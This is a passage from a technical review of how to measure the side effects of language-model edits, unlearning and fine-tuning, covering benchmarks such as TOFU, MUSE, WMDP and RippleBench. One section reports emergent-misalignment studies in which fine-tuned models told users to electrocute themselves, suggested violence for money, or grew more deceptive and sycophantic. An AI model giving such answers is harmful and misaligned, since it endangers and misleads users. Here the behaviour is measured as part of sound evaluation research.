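For every input, the output therefore moves along the same direction u, by an amount that depends on how closely k aligns with v. In the six-layer model of one network, this amount averaged 19.2 for facts about the same subject and 3.8 for facts with the same relation. The gap was smaller in the other models.

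Edits to subjects with more links caused more damage, at least in networks where a few entities have many links, as in real knowledge graphs. The rank correlation between a subject's number of links and the damage was between 0.82 and 0.94 in these networks, but only about 0.3 in networks with evenly spread links. Among facts about the edited subject, the damaged ones tended to have relations similar to the edited one.

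These experiments used tiny models and a single editor, so the percentages may not carry over to large language models. But the results show how much the choice of probe set can matter. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts are about other subjects with the same relation, and in Takahashi and colleagues' experiments the edits left such facts almost unchanged.

*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding vulnerable facts in advance by comparing a model's internal representations of facts. The researchers applied it to 11,427 facts, and its predictions correlated with actual ripple effects 62% better, on average, than those of earlier methods. The method could help researchers choose probe questions, but it only predicts where changes will occur, so someone still has to decide whether those changes are right.

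### Separating consequences from damage

The main obstacle to a clean side-effect ratio is deciding which changes count as consequences of an edit and which count as damage. The answer depends on what else one takes to be true, and an edit rarely specifies this. Whoever builds the test has to decide, so the ratio rests partly on that person's judgement.

RippleEdits illustrates the second step. It uses Prince's mother as an example of a fact that should stay the same, but one of the rules for generating its tests is that siblings have the same mother. If Carminowe becomes Prince's sibling, either one of them needs a new mother or they are half-siblings, and the edit doesn't specify which.

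*Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) uses software to extract rules from a knowledge graph. It reports a gap of up to 24% between small GPT-2 models' scores on edited facts and their scores on facts that the rules derive from those edits. One example rule is that spouses share a nationality. If an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian, the rule requires her husband's nationality to change too, which many people would call damage.

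The consequences of an edit can also depend on other edits. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that 998 of the 3,000 answers in a widely used part of MQuAKE were wrong if a model received all the edits at once, because an edit made for one question altered a fact that another relied on. Zhong and colleagues corrected the errors in September 2024, which they could do because the benchmark lists every edit, whereas nobody has a complete list of a model's background beliefs.

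*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) treats editing as belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should adjust its beliefs to new information. There is no single accepted theory of this. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, both Canadian or both something else. Often a new fact should only change how likely another claim is. Learning that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should alter the probability that it is venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much. The right response also depends on the model's prior beliefs, and a model that imitates many different authors may not have a single set of beliefs to revise.

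Their solution was to build a small world in which the right answer is exact. They trained a model with 83 million weights on artificial sentences about people and things, in which some properties depend on others. For instance, a person's place of education affects their likely occupation. A Bayesian model, which updates probabilities according to the evidence, calculates what the language model ought to believe after an edit:

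p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school)

The sum runs over all possible schools. Suppose there are two schools, A and B, and 80% of people from A and 10% of people from B become architects. If the model assigns a 90% probability to someone having attended A, the probability that this person is an architect is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. After an edit that raises the probability of B to 95%, it should be 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.135. An edited model that still gave 0.73 would pass a locality test on this question, even though its answer should have changed.

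Hase and colleagues used a light form of fine-tuning, and every edit succeeded on its own prompt. When an edit should also have changed the answer about a dependent property, the model was right only 1% of the time. Its answers about other subjects hardly changed. The researchers could distinguish an edit's consequences from damage exactly, but only because they had decided which properties depend on which and how much evidence each edit should count for.

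However, researchers may not need to settle every case to compare editors. Some cases are clear. An edit about Prince should apply to Prince Roger Nelson, and an edit to the capital of France should not change the model's answer about Poland's population. Researchers can calculate the ratio twice, counting the disputed questions first as consequences of the edit and then as unrelated to it. If the same editor does better both times, the dispute doesn't affect the ranking.

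This reply is weaker if most of the change is in answers to disputed questions. This could happen, because Takahashi and colleagues found most of the damage among facts about the edited subject, and many of the disputes are also about such facts. The clear cases should therefore include some close to the edit, such as Messi's place of birth after his transfer.

### Three groups of inputs

A side-effect test should have three groups of inputs. The target group contains the edited question and its paraphrases. The entailed group contains questions whose answers should change as a result of the edit, and the unrelated group contains questions whose answers should stay the same. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) already scores editors similarly, with separate figures for the edited fact, multi-step questions that depend on it, and unrelated questions.

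Suppose each group has ten questions, and two editors both change all ten target answers as intended. Editor A also updates eight of the entailed answers correctly and alters one unrelated answer. Editor B updates two entailed answers and alters two unrelated ones. Using the share of answers changed as the measure, the side-effect ratios are:

| Treatment of entailed questions | Editor A | Editor B |
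|---|---|---|
| Counted as off-target | (9/20) / (10/10) = 0.45 | (4/20) / (10/10) = 0.20 |
| Counted as target | (1/10) / (18/20) = 0.11 | (2/10) / (12/20) = 0.33 |
| Reported separately | (1/10) / (10/10) = 0.10 | (2/10) / (10/10) = 0.20 |

The first row favours editor B, which spread its edits less and damaged more. The other two favour editor A.

Published results can show a similar effect. In Huang and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, MEMIT correctly updated 58.2% of the entailed facts and damaged 65.9% of the facts it should have preserved. GLAME, an editor that uses a knowledge graph to spread edits to related facts, correctly updated 68.2% and damaged 54.5%. If both editors had made the target change in full, their ratios of off-target to target change would be 0.66 and 0.54, counting only damage to the preserved facts as off-target. If the correct updates to entailed facts also counted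 as off-target, with the two groups weighted equally, the ratios would be 0.62 and 0.61, and GLAME's advantage would almost disappear.

The two effects can also vary fairly independently, which is another reason to report them separately. When Huang and colleagues removed the part of their editor that protects facts meant to stay unchanged, the preservation scores fell by 16 and 19 points, but the scores for wanted spread fell by less than 2.

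Distance from the base model is a sufficient measure for questions unrelated to the edit. When the edit entails a new answer, the score should be the share of answers that changed correctly, because most of the failures that Cohen and colleagues examined were also changed answers, and distance alone can't distinguish those from correct ones.

### Skills have consequences too

Optimizers usually train skills rather than single facts, and the entailed group is harder to define for a skill. Suppose a model becomes better at chemistry after training on arithmetic, two of the subjects in Hoy, Wang and Pan's experiments. The improvement is an off-target change, but researchers would normally call it transfer and welcome it.

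Some chemistry questions require arithmetic, such as working out how many grams of a substance a reaction produces. Others, such as naming the substance's colour, require only recall. Better arithmetic may therefore improve some chemistry answers, though it does not logically have to. Researchers could sort the chemistry questions into these two groups before training. They would then count better answers to the calculation questions as a consequence of the trained skill, and any change in answers to the recall questions, good or bad, as unrelated.

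The sorting would involve judgement, as it does for facts. Training on arithmetic might also teach a model to check its work, which could help with almost any question. One researcher might count this checking as part of the skill, and another as a separate change in behaviour. When comparing optimizers, it is more important that researchers fix the groups before seeing the results and use the same groups for every optimizer. They should also report accuracy next to divergence, so that readers who would group the questions differently can see which changes were improvements.

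## Unlearning: retain sets and retrained reference models

Anyone who tests a model edit has to decide which other answers should stay the same. In unlearning, developers decide this in advance by dividing the data into a forget set and a retain set. Sometimes they can also retrain the model without the forget set. The retrained model serves as a reference for the ideal outcome because it shows what the model would have been without that data. Any difference between the unlearned model and this reference, beyond the chance differences between training runs, is an error. Either the unlearned model still shows traces of the forget set, or unlearning has had a side effect and changed something it should have left alone.

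Retraining a large language model from scratch is usually too expensive. Two widely used benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, instead introduce the forget set in a short round of fine-tuning, so researchers can get the reference model by repeating only the fine-tuning, without the forget set.

### TOFU: forgetting invented authors

The unlearning benchmark *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning; Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 fictional authors. GPT-4 invented them and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and a smaller model, Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs to produce the base models. An unlearning method must make a base model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. For the reference model, they fine-tuned a fresh copy on the other authors only. Because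 the missing authors are fictional, the reference model cannot have learned about them elsewhere.

To measure forgetting, they calculate a "truth ratio" for each question q:

truth ratio = (average of P(wrong answer | q)^(1/length) over five wrong answers) / P(correct answer | q)^(1/length)

Length is the number of tokens in the answer, and the exponent keeps long answers from scoring lower just for being long. The correct answer is paraphrased because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the original wording. One question is which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in; the correct answer is historical fiction, and a wrong one is romance. Suppose the base model gives the correct answer a length-adjusted probability of 0.6 and the wrong answers 0.3 on average, so the truth ratio is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. If unlearning changes these figures to 0.4 and 0.36, the ratio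 rises to 0.36/0.4 = 0.9.

Even a model trained without any text about Montenegro will assign some genres a higher probability than others, so no particular ratio indicates perfect forgetting. Maini and colleagues therefore calculate the ratio for every question in the forget set, with both the unlearned model and the reference, and compare the two distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. They call this p-value the forget quality. If it is below 0.05, the test distinguishes the unlearned model from the reference. For a Llama model trained on all the authors, the forget quality was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

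A high p-value is weaker evidence than it seems, because the p-value also depends on the number of questions. A largest gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.4 with two authors to forget (40 questions), but about 2 × 10⁻⁷ with 20 authors (400 questions). Forget quality therefore can't be compared between forget sets of different sizes.

TOFU tests for side effects with three sets of questions, which cover the retained invented authors, real authors, and world facts. On each set, Maini and colleagues measure the probability of the correct answer, how much of its wording the model reproduces, and a rescaled truth ratio. "Model utility" is the harmonic mean of these nine scores, which falls sharply if any one is low. For example, eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.72 but a harmonic mean of 0.30.

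Maini and colleagues tried four methods, and none did well on both measures. With two authors to forget, no method reached a forget quality of 0.05. With larger forget sets, the models that reached high forget quality became unusable, and some produced gibberish. Later methods have done better. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 on the smallest forget set.

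### How much forgetting is enough

The reference model also shows how far the target should move. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on BBC news articles published after that model's release, and trained the reference on the retained articles only. They scored each model's answers to questions about the articles by word overlap with the correct answers. The table gives some of their results, with a side-effect ratio calculated as the fall in the retain score divided by the fall in the forget score:

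| Model | Forget-set score | Retain-set score | Side-effect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.9 | 55.2 | – |
| Retrained reference | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0.01 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.86 |
| Gradient ascent, plus training on the retain set | 31.0 | 27.3 | 0.85 |
| Gradient ascent, plus a KL penalty on the retain set | 50.2 | 44.8 | 0.76 |

Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, the reverse of ordinary training. Used alone, it destroyed all the knowledge that the test measures. Adding training on the retain set saved about half of the knowledge meant to be retained, but the ratio hardly changed. This is because gradient ascent alone lowered the forget score by 63.9 points, instead of the 30.8 needed to match the retrained reference model, and the excess enlarged the ratio's denominator. Dividing by 30.8 gives ratios of 1.79 without the retain training and 0.91 with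 it. The KL penalty produced the lowest ratio of the three methods, but it achieved less than half of the required forgetting.

The measured side effects of a method can also depend on whether it is compared with the base model or the reference. In a second test, Lee and colleagues used the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and a fan encyclopedia about them as the retain set. The base model scored 66.9 on the encyclopedia and the reference scored 74.5. A method that left every answer about the encyclopedia unchanged would have no side effects compared with the base model, but would score 7.6 points below the reference.

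MUSE has six criteria, including whether a model can still recite the forgotten text and how well methods handle larger or repeated unlearning requests. Another is privacy leakage, which Lee and colleagues measure by testing whether an attacker can distinguish forgotten text from text the model never saw. A method can also fail this test by making the forgotten text abnormally improbable, because the attacker can then infer that the text was once in the training data.

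### WMDP: no reference model

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can lose knowledge that would help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It uses multiple-choice questions on these subjects as a proxy for the hazardous knowledge. *ICCU* (2026) explains that researchers apply unlearning directly to an off-the-shelf model because such knowledge is scattered through the pretraining text. A retrained reference model would require filtering that text and training from scratch.

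Li and colleagues instead check that scores fall on WMDP but change little on MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Their method, CUT, lowered the MMLU score of Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the score on virology, one of the 57 subjects, fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly worse than guessing among four options. If every subject counts equally, this drop lowers the average by only about half a point.

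Without a reference, we can't tell how much of the loss in virology is damage. A model that had never read about enhancing viruses would probably know somewhat less about viruses in general, but nobody knows how much less.

### The NeurIPS competition

Training involves random choices, so even two reference models differ from each other. The first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, accounted for this by using 512 reference models. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the contest, which attracted 1,121 teams. They were given a model that estimates people's age group from photographs and had to make it forget roughly 2% of its training images.

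The organisers ran each entry 512 times and compared the resulting models with the 512 retrained ones. For every forgotten photograph, they recorded each model's confidence in the correct age group. They then looked for the rule that best distinguished unlearned from retrained models by this number. From the rule's two error rates, a and b, they calculated

ε = the larger of ln((1 − δ − a)/b) and ln((1 − δ − b)/a)

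where δ is a small constant. If the best rule is no better than a coin toss, both error rates are 0.5 and ε is about 0. If both are 0.25, ε is about 1.1. Each photograph earned points that halved with every rise of 0.5 in ε, and the average of these points was the forgetting score F. The final score also took accuracy into account:

final score = F × (retain accuracy / retain accuracy of retrained models) × (test accuracy / test accuracy of retrained models)

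Several leading entries beat the published methods. The entry with the best forgetting score removed 99% of the model's weights, and its score fell the most after the adjustment for accuracy. Some methods harmed accuracy on the retain set more than accuracy on new photographs, and others did the reverse. The final score can't distinguish these cases, because keeping 90% of retain accuracy and all of test accuracy gives the same result as keeping all of retain accuracy and 90% of test accuracy. A side-effect ratio could therefore favour one method if its probe set came only from the training data and another if it used new examples.

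This kind of evaluation takes a lot of computation. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that if checking an unlearned model takes more computation than retraining it, there is little reason to use unlearning. They suggest testing a method once and reusing it, which spreads the computation over many uses, but reuse requires evidence that the method behaves similarly on new data.

### Forgetting that does not last

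A model may stop answering direct questions about a fact but still retain it. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six unlearning methods on three language models with questions that reach the forgotten fact indirectly. It also tried to recover the knowledge, for example by storing the weights at lower precision, which can erase the small changes that unlearning made. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this brought back 86% of the direct answers that gradient ascent had seemingly removed.

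Each method received scores for forgetting, robustness to recovery, and performance on reasoning tasks compared with the original model. No method did well on all three. On Llama and a set of general facts, PALU scored 93.0% for forgetting and 87.1% for robustness but kept only 49.9% of the reasoning performance. RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representations of the topic to be forgotten, kept 99.2% but removed little knowledge, and what it did remove was easy to recover.

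These results affect the denominator of a side-effect ratio. A method that only suppresses direct answers would appear to produce a large target change with few side effects. However, Qian and colleagues measured forgetting against the original model, with no retrained reference. Some of their questions can be answered by eliminating alternatives, and a model that never learned the fact might also get some of these right. Part of the apparent leakage may therefore be ordinary inference.

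### Training on the retain set and then testing on it

Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, write the usual unlearning objective as

L = L_retain + λ · L_forget

The first term is the ordinary loss on the retain set, the second rewards errors on the forget set, and λ sets the balance between them. If researchers also measure side effects on the retain set, a good score may show only that the model was trained on those examples.

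Maini and colleagues acknowledge that TOFU gives methods the exact retain set, which developers would find hard to assemble in practice. Lee and colleagues trained on the text in their retain set for some methods, stopped training early if the model's score on questions about that text fell below the reference model's, and used the same questions for the final measure of side effects.

An experiment in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna et al., 2025) suggests how misleading this can be. When gradient ascent was combined with training on TOFU's retain set, the truth score on that set fell by 0.07, from 0.46 to 0.39. On the questions about world facts and real authors, which were not in the training loss, it rose by 0.18 and 0.20. The scores therefore changed most on the questions the method did not train on, and because they rose, the change would count as a benefit in model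 utility. Other combinations did not show this pattern. With a KL penalty instead of the retain training, the scores fell by about 0.3 on all three sets.

Studies that test on new questions provide more direct evidence. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) found that models appeared to forget and retain well on a benchmark that tests retention on its training questions. New questions, ranging from the forgotten topic to distant ones, revealed substantial forgetting of things the models should have kept. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) describes the same problem in models that process both images and text, where the gap between results on training and test questions was larger than for text alone. It concedes that testing on the training data may be adequate when the target is an exact string, such as a credit card number.

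Retain training can evidently preserve more than the examples it contains, though, so reuse of the retain set does not explain all successful retention. *RA²* (2026) varied the number of distinct retain passages from 500 down to 25 while keeping the amount of training constant. The score on MMLU, whose questions do not come from those passages, was 56.6% with 500 passages and 56.0% with 25.

The remedy is to keep some retained data out of training. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025), for example, set aside 400 of TOFU's questions for evaluation. Similarly, if one optimizer penalizes changes to the model's answers on certain prompts, the probe set should exclude those prompts.

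### Damage by distance from the forgotten topic

Even a fresh probe set can understate the damage if all its questions are far from the target. In one of Maini and colleagues' experiments, performance fell sharply on questions about the invented authors in the retain set, less on questions about real authors, and hardly at all on world facts. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) found a similar pattern in image classifiers, where the damage was mainly to retained images whose representations in the model were close to those of the forgotten class.

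Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measure this damage as a curve. For every distance x from the forgotten topic, they calculate

R(x) = average over topics c at distance x of [accuracy of base model on c − accuracy of unlearned model on c]

They extracted 584 topics from WMDP's biology questions and found up to 1,000 Wikipedia articles for each, ranked by how similarly another model represents the article and the topic. For influenza B, the closest articles include other influenza viruses, those ranked between 250 and 500 include herd immunity and DNA sequencing, and those beyond 500 are unrelated. A language model then wrote questions about each article, 352,961 in all.

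Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct. Accuracy always fell most near the forgotten topic, and for nearly all methods the loss shrank with distance from it. With ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge, the loss shrank smoothly. Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with training on retained data, and TAR, which is designed to resist later tampering, caused steep losses at all distances. Earlier work had tested the same eight models on MMLU and reported only minimal losses.

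The curves also changed during training. ELM's accuracy dropped early and then partly recovered, while RMU's declined steadily, so the stopping point affects which method looks better. ELM's curves were almost identical across four model families, and Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the shape of the curve is mainly a property of the unlearning method. This is encouraging for efforts to characterise optimizers by their side effects, but the evidence covers only ELM on all four families and RMU on two.

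Most of the methods also reduced accuracy much more on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the closest topics. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that these methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying concepts. The intended change was therefore narrower than it appeared from the WMDP score, even though the methods also damaged performance on distant topics.

The distances are approximate. Articles about the herbicide Agent Orange are mixed with ones about the colour and the fruit. Human judges agreed with the ranking when one article was close and the other distant, but did no better than chance when both were distant. The correct answer is C for 44% of the questions and A for only 10%, so a badly damaged model that always chose the same letter could score well above or below the 25% expected from guessing. This would distort the curve where the damage is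 worst.

Protecting nearby knowledge may also weaken forgetting of the target. When *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) constrained an image classifier to preserve the classes closest to the forgotten one from the start of unlearning, the classifier forgot less. Real forgetting may require some loss near the target, and a ratio averaged over all distances doesn't show how a method balanced forgetting against preserving nearby knowledge. Researchers should therefore report the ratio separately for each distance, using the same questions for every method.

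### What the reference would be for an optimizer

To compare optimizers the way unlearning researchers compare their methods, we would need a reference model that has the new skill and is otherwise unchanged. Unlearning researchers can easily make their reference model because their target is a set of data, so they retrain without it. Nothing similar works for a skill. If we have trained a model to do arithmetic, leaving out that training gives back the base model, which lacks the skill.

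Researchers could build a composite model that sends arithmetic questions to the trained model and all others to the base model. But they would have to decide which questions count as arithmetic, which is hard for cases like chemistry calculations. On all other questions, the composite would be the base model, so comparing with it would add nothing to a comparison with the base model.

A skill also doesn't determine a unique model. Two models may solve the same 70% of arithmetic problems, one with long explanations and the other with short ones, and either could serve as the ideal. Unlearning avoids this ambiguity by defining the reference as whatever the original learning algorithm produces without the forget set. A comparison of optimizers can't hold the algorithm fixed, because the algorithm is what it is testing. If the reference came from gradient descent, other models trained by gradient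 descent would plausibly resemble it more than models trained by evolution strategies, and would score better for that reason alone.

Two parts of the method do carry over. Running each optimizer several times with different random choices, as the NeurIPS organisers did with retraining, shows how much its results vary by chance. Researchers could also run the same optimizer on the same prompts for the same number of steps, but with random rewards, to measure how much it changes behaviour when there is nothing to learn. This matters especially for evolution strategies, whose random changes can accumulate as drift. The control would be imperfect, because random rewards may push a model in directions that real rewards would not.

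## Side effects that a fixed set of questions misses

A side-effect ratio measures changes only on the questions in its probe set, usually a few thousand at most, which someone chose because they expected them to matter. A low ratio means that little changed on those questions, but it is weak evidence about the model's other behavior. Several interventions that looked harmless on standard tests had serious side effects elsewhere.

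### Edits that break the whole model

An edit can pass specificity tests and still damage a model's general abilities. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that a single ROME edit could cause such damage. After they edited GPT-J to say that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, the model could no longer write coherent text.

They detected such collapses with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary human text:

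perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(tokenᵢ | preceding tokens) )

The unedited GPT-J has a perplexity of about 50, the same as a model that gave every token a probability of 1/50. The most damaging edit raised GPT-J's perplexity to 184,391.

The table compares two edits to GPT-2 XL. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning with two-option questions, so random guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

| Edit | Locality | Perplexity | PIQA accuracy |
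|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.4 | 70.8% |
| Maker of the software Motion: Apple → Microsoft | 1 | 6,274.7 | 54.6% |
| Headquarters of Vanderbilt University: Nashville → Toronto | 0 | 68.4 | 70.8% |

The locality score was perfect for the edit that ruined the model and zero for the edit that left its general abilities intact. Yang and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the small number of unrelated questions used to compute the score and to the simplicity of the task, which is to complete a short phrase.

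Such collapses were rare. In a dataset of 21,919 edits, ROME caused 77 on GPT-2 XL, 85 on GPT-J and 21 on Llama2-7B. Earlier studies probably missed them because they tested a sample of edits or reported averages. Even if all 85 collapsed versions of GPT-J did as badly on PIQA as the worst one, the average accuracy over all edits would fall by less than 0.1 points, assuming Yang and colleagues tried every edit in the dataset.

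Damage is more common when edits accumulate in one model. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied ROME repeatedly to Llama2-7B. The model's MMLU score was 45.9% before editing, 44.2% after 20 edits, 27.0% after 50 and 0.07% after 100. By then, it answered a mathematics problem with an endless string of numbers. With MEMIT, the score was still 44.3% after 100 edits but fell to zero after 500.

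The model that ROME had ruined with 100 edits did better than the base model on two safety tests. Its score rose from 25.2% to 27.3% on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and from 42.8% to 49.8% on ToxiGen, where the model judges whether a statement is toxic. Each ToxiGen question has two possible answers, so 49.8% is about what random guessing would score. A researcher who used only these tests might conclude that the edits had made the model slightly safer.

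General benchmarks would catch a collapse, but they can miss smaller failures. In *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an edit meant to make a model state that the basketball player Klay Thompson had changed teams. Before the edit, the model correctly answered that his teammate Steph Curry had played only for the Golden State Warriors, but afterward it answered that Curry had also won a championship with the Toronto Raptors. The edit still had perfect scores for success and locality. These scores usually depend on the first token of an answer, so they can miss later errors.

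To find such problems, Gu and colleagues asked each question in several wordings and sampled several answers to each. They averaged the variation between answers to the same wording and the variation between wordings to get an uncertainty U, and calculated its relative growth:

ΔU = (U after the edit − U before the edit) / U before the edit

Uncertainty grew by 12% to 87% in all 36 reported combinations of model, editor and dataset. People also rated answers from 0 to 5 in a small study with 20 main questions. With the editor AlphaEdit, edit success and locality were both above 96%, but the average rating on one group of related questions fell from 3.60 to 2.90.

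The two measures agreed only loosely. ROME increased uncertainty the most, but MEMIT caused the largest total fall in ratings. Changing a fact may also normally add some uncertainty, and a model that confidently repeats the same error would have low uncertainty.

### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

Emergent misalignment is a clearer case of a side effect far from the target. Betley and colleagues found broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the misaligned answers, including advice to users to electrocute themselves and suggestions of violence as a way to make money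 quickly.

Emergent misalignment also occurs outside code and supervised fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports broad misalignment in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on bad advice in several fields, including car maintenance, but not after fine-tuning on good advice. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad advice also caused misalignment.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. They sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment but above 50 for coherence. Training on 40 examples of safe advice seemed to undo the misalignment and protect the model from further bad training. But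 the safe answers were longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. Surface features of the training data can therefore affect how large and how lasting a side effect appears.

Most ordinary retain-set tests would have missed emergent misalignment. Coding questions stay within the subject of the training. Neighbourhood prompts test facts, and a model can know which city a university is in and still give dangerous advice. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) replicated emergent misalignment and found that scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell in some subjects. However, they note that this benchmark overlooks toxicity and deception.

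Even a safety test can miss this kind of side effect. Rao and colleagues found no strong signal on StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model complies with harmful requests, because the change mainly affected answers to harmless questions. A suitable retain-set test would have needed open-ended questions on unrelated subjects and a judge that rated complete answers.

The test would also have needed many answers. Kassem and colleagues found harmful or toxic answers to about 4.7% of prompts in a smaller Qwen coding model. If every answer had a 4.7% chance of being harmful, asking eight questions once each would produce no harmful answers 68% of the time, because 0.953⁸ ≈ 0.68. With 50 answers to each of the eight questions, we would expect about 19 harmful ones.

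Domingues and colleagues criticise the small question sets used in this field, which range from about fifty questions to fewer than ten. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They compare each fine-tuned model with its own base model and exclude items on the topic of the training data. For 12 of the 13 training datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers.

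In a study of eight models, fine-tuned models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed. Two optimizers could likewise produce the same overall rate while one made a model more deceptive and the other made it more discriminatory. The study's test items came from established benchmarks, so evaluators already had much of the material they needed to detect such changes, but they had little reason to use it on a model trained to write code.

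### Searching for changes that nobody predicted

Instead of deciding in advance what might change, researchers can compare two models' answers and look for differences. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automated this process:

1. They group prompts by topic, and the base model and the altered model both answer them.
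2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ.
3. Another language model receives the hypothesis and new answers, without being told which model wrote them, and scores how well each answer fits the description of either model.
4. A statistical test checks whether these scores distinguish the two models. A correction for multiple tests limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

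The third step uses new answers to prompts that were not used to write the hypothesis, because any two sets of 20 answers will differ in some way by chance.

Pope and colleagues first tested the method on known changes by instructing a model to adopt one of 36 personalities. They recovered the personality in every run, even though they used only prompts about other traits. They then studied three real interventions on Llama models: training on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 (distillation), making ten ROME edits, and training to forget Harry Potter.

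The prompts came from TruthfulQA and two other collections. Persona covers personality and values, and BOLD contains openings of texts for a model to continue. The table gives the average number of hypotheses that passed the test over three runs:

| Intervention | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten ROME edits | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
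| Unlearning | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

The distilled model kept to the question more often and rejected harm more consistently, so some of its side effects were improvements. The unlearned model left slightly more answers blank or vague and made slightly more factual errors.

The edited model often brought up politics involving Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the ten edits concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, so this was probably spillover from that edit. The usual version of the Persona test, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", had shown almost no change in this model.

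On Persona, distillation produced more than twice as many validated differences as editing, but on BOLD it produced fewer. Which intervention appears to have wider side effects therefore depends on the dataset, although the counts don't measure the size of the changes and the interventions started from different Llama models.

A hypothesis often combines several differences, and passing the test doesn't confirm each of them. For example, some hypotheses describe the edited model as more willing to justify harm or deception, and this claim would need its own test. Pope and colleagues also warn that their method may miss rare failures because it compares typical answers.

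### Comparing the insides of two models

A model's internal activity might reveal changes that no test prompt brings out. Kassem and colleagues developed MNEME to find such changes. They run the base model and the altered model on the same 200 million tokens of general text and record the activations, the numbers that a middle layer computes for each token. They then train a "cross-coder", a small network that describes both models' activations with one shared list of roughly 100,000 features, of which only a few are active at a time.

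The method measures how much each feature contributes to reconstructing each model's activations. The intervention has amplified the features that contribute more afterward and suppressed those that contribute less. A language model then reads the texts that most strongly activate each feature and describes what they have in common, such as religious content. The method doesn't require access to the data used in the intervention.

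Kassem and colleagues used MNEME to predict which MMLU subjects three models would do worse on after unlearning the hazardous knowledge in WMDP. They report accuracies of 92% to 98%, compared with 47% for random guesses. For emergent misalignment, they tested whether the amplified features matched the harmful behaviour, and they report an accuracy of 68.2% in their results table but 50% in their introduction. In the table, precision is 100% and accuracy equals recall, which is possible only if the test included no cases where the right answer was "no match". If so, the test can't measure how often MNEME raises false alarms.

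MNEME also depends on a sample of inputs, because it can compare a feature only if the general text activates it. Kassem and colleagues acknowledge that such text may not cover rare or specialised abilities well. Feature descriptions can be wrong, and a changed feature doesn't prove that the model's answers changed or that the intervention was the cause. The method needs access to activations, which outside researchers don't have for proprietary models.

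### Probing beyond written questions

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, extend coverage by testing inputs that nobody has written. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers take a CounterFact prompt and add random noise to the embeddings of its subject, its relation or the whole prompt. They call the results "embedding-virtualized knowledge". They give the same altered input to the base and edited models and compare the final internal states, h and h′, by cosine similarity:

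embedding stability = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

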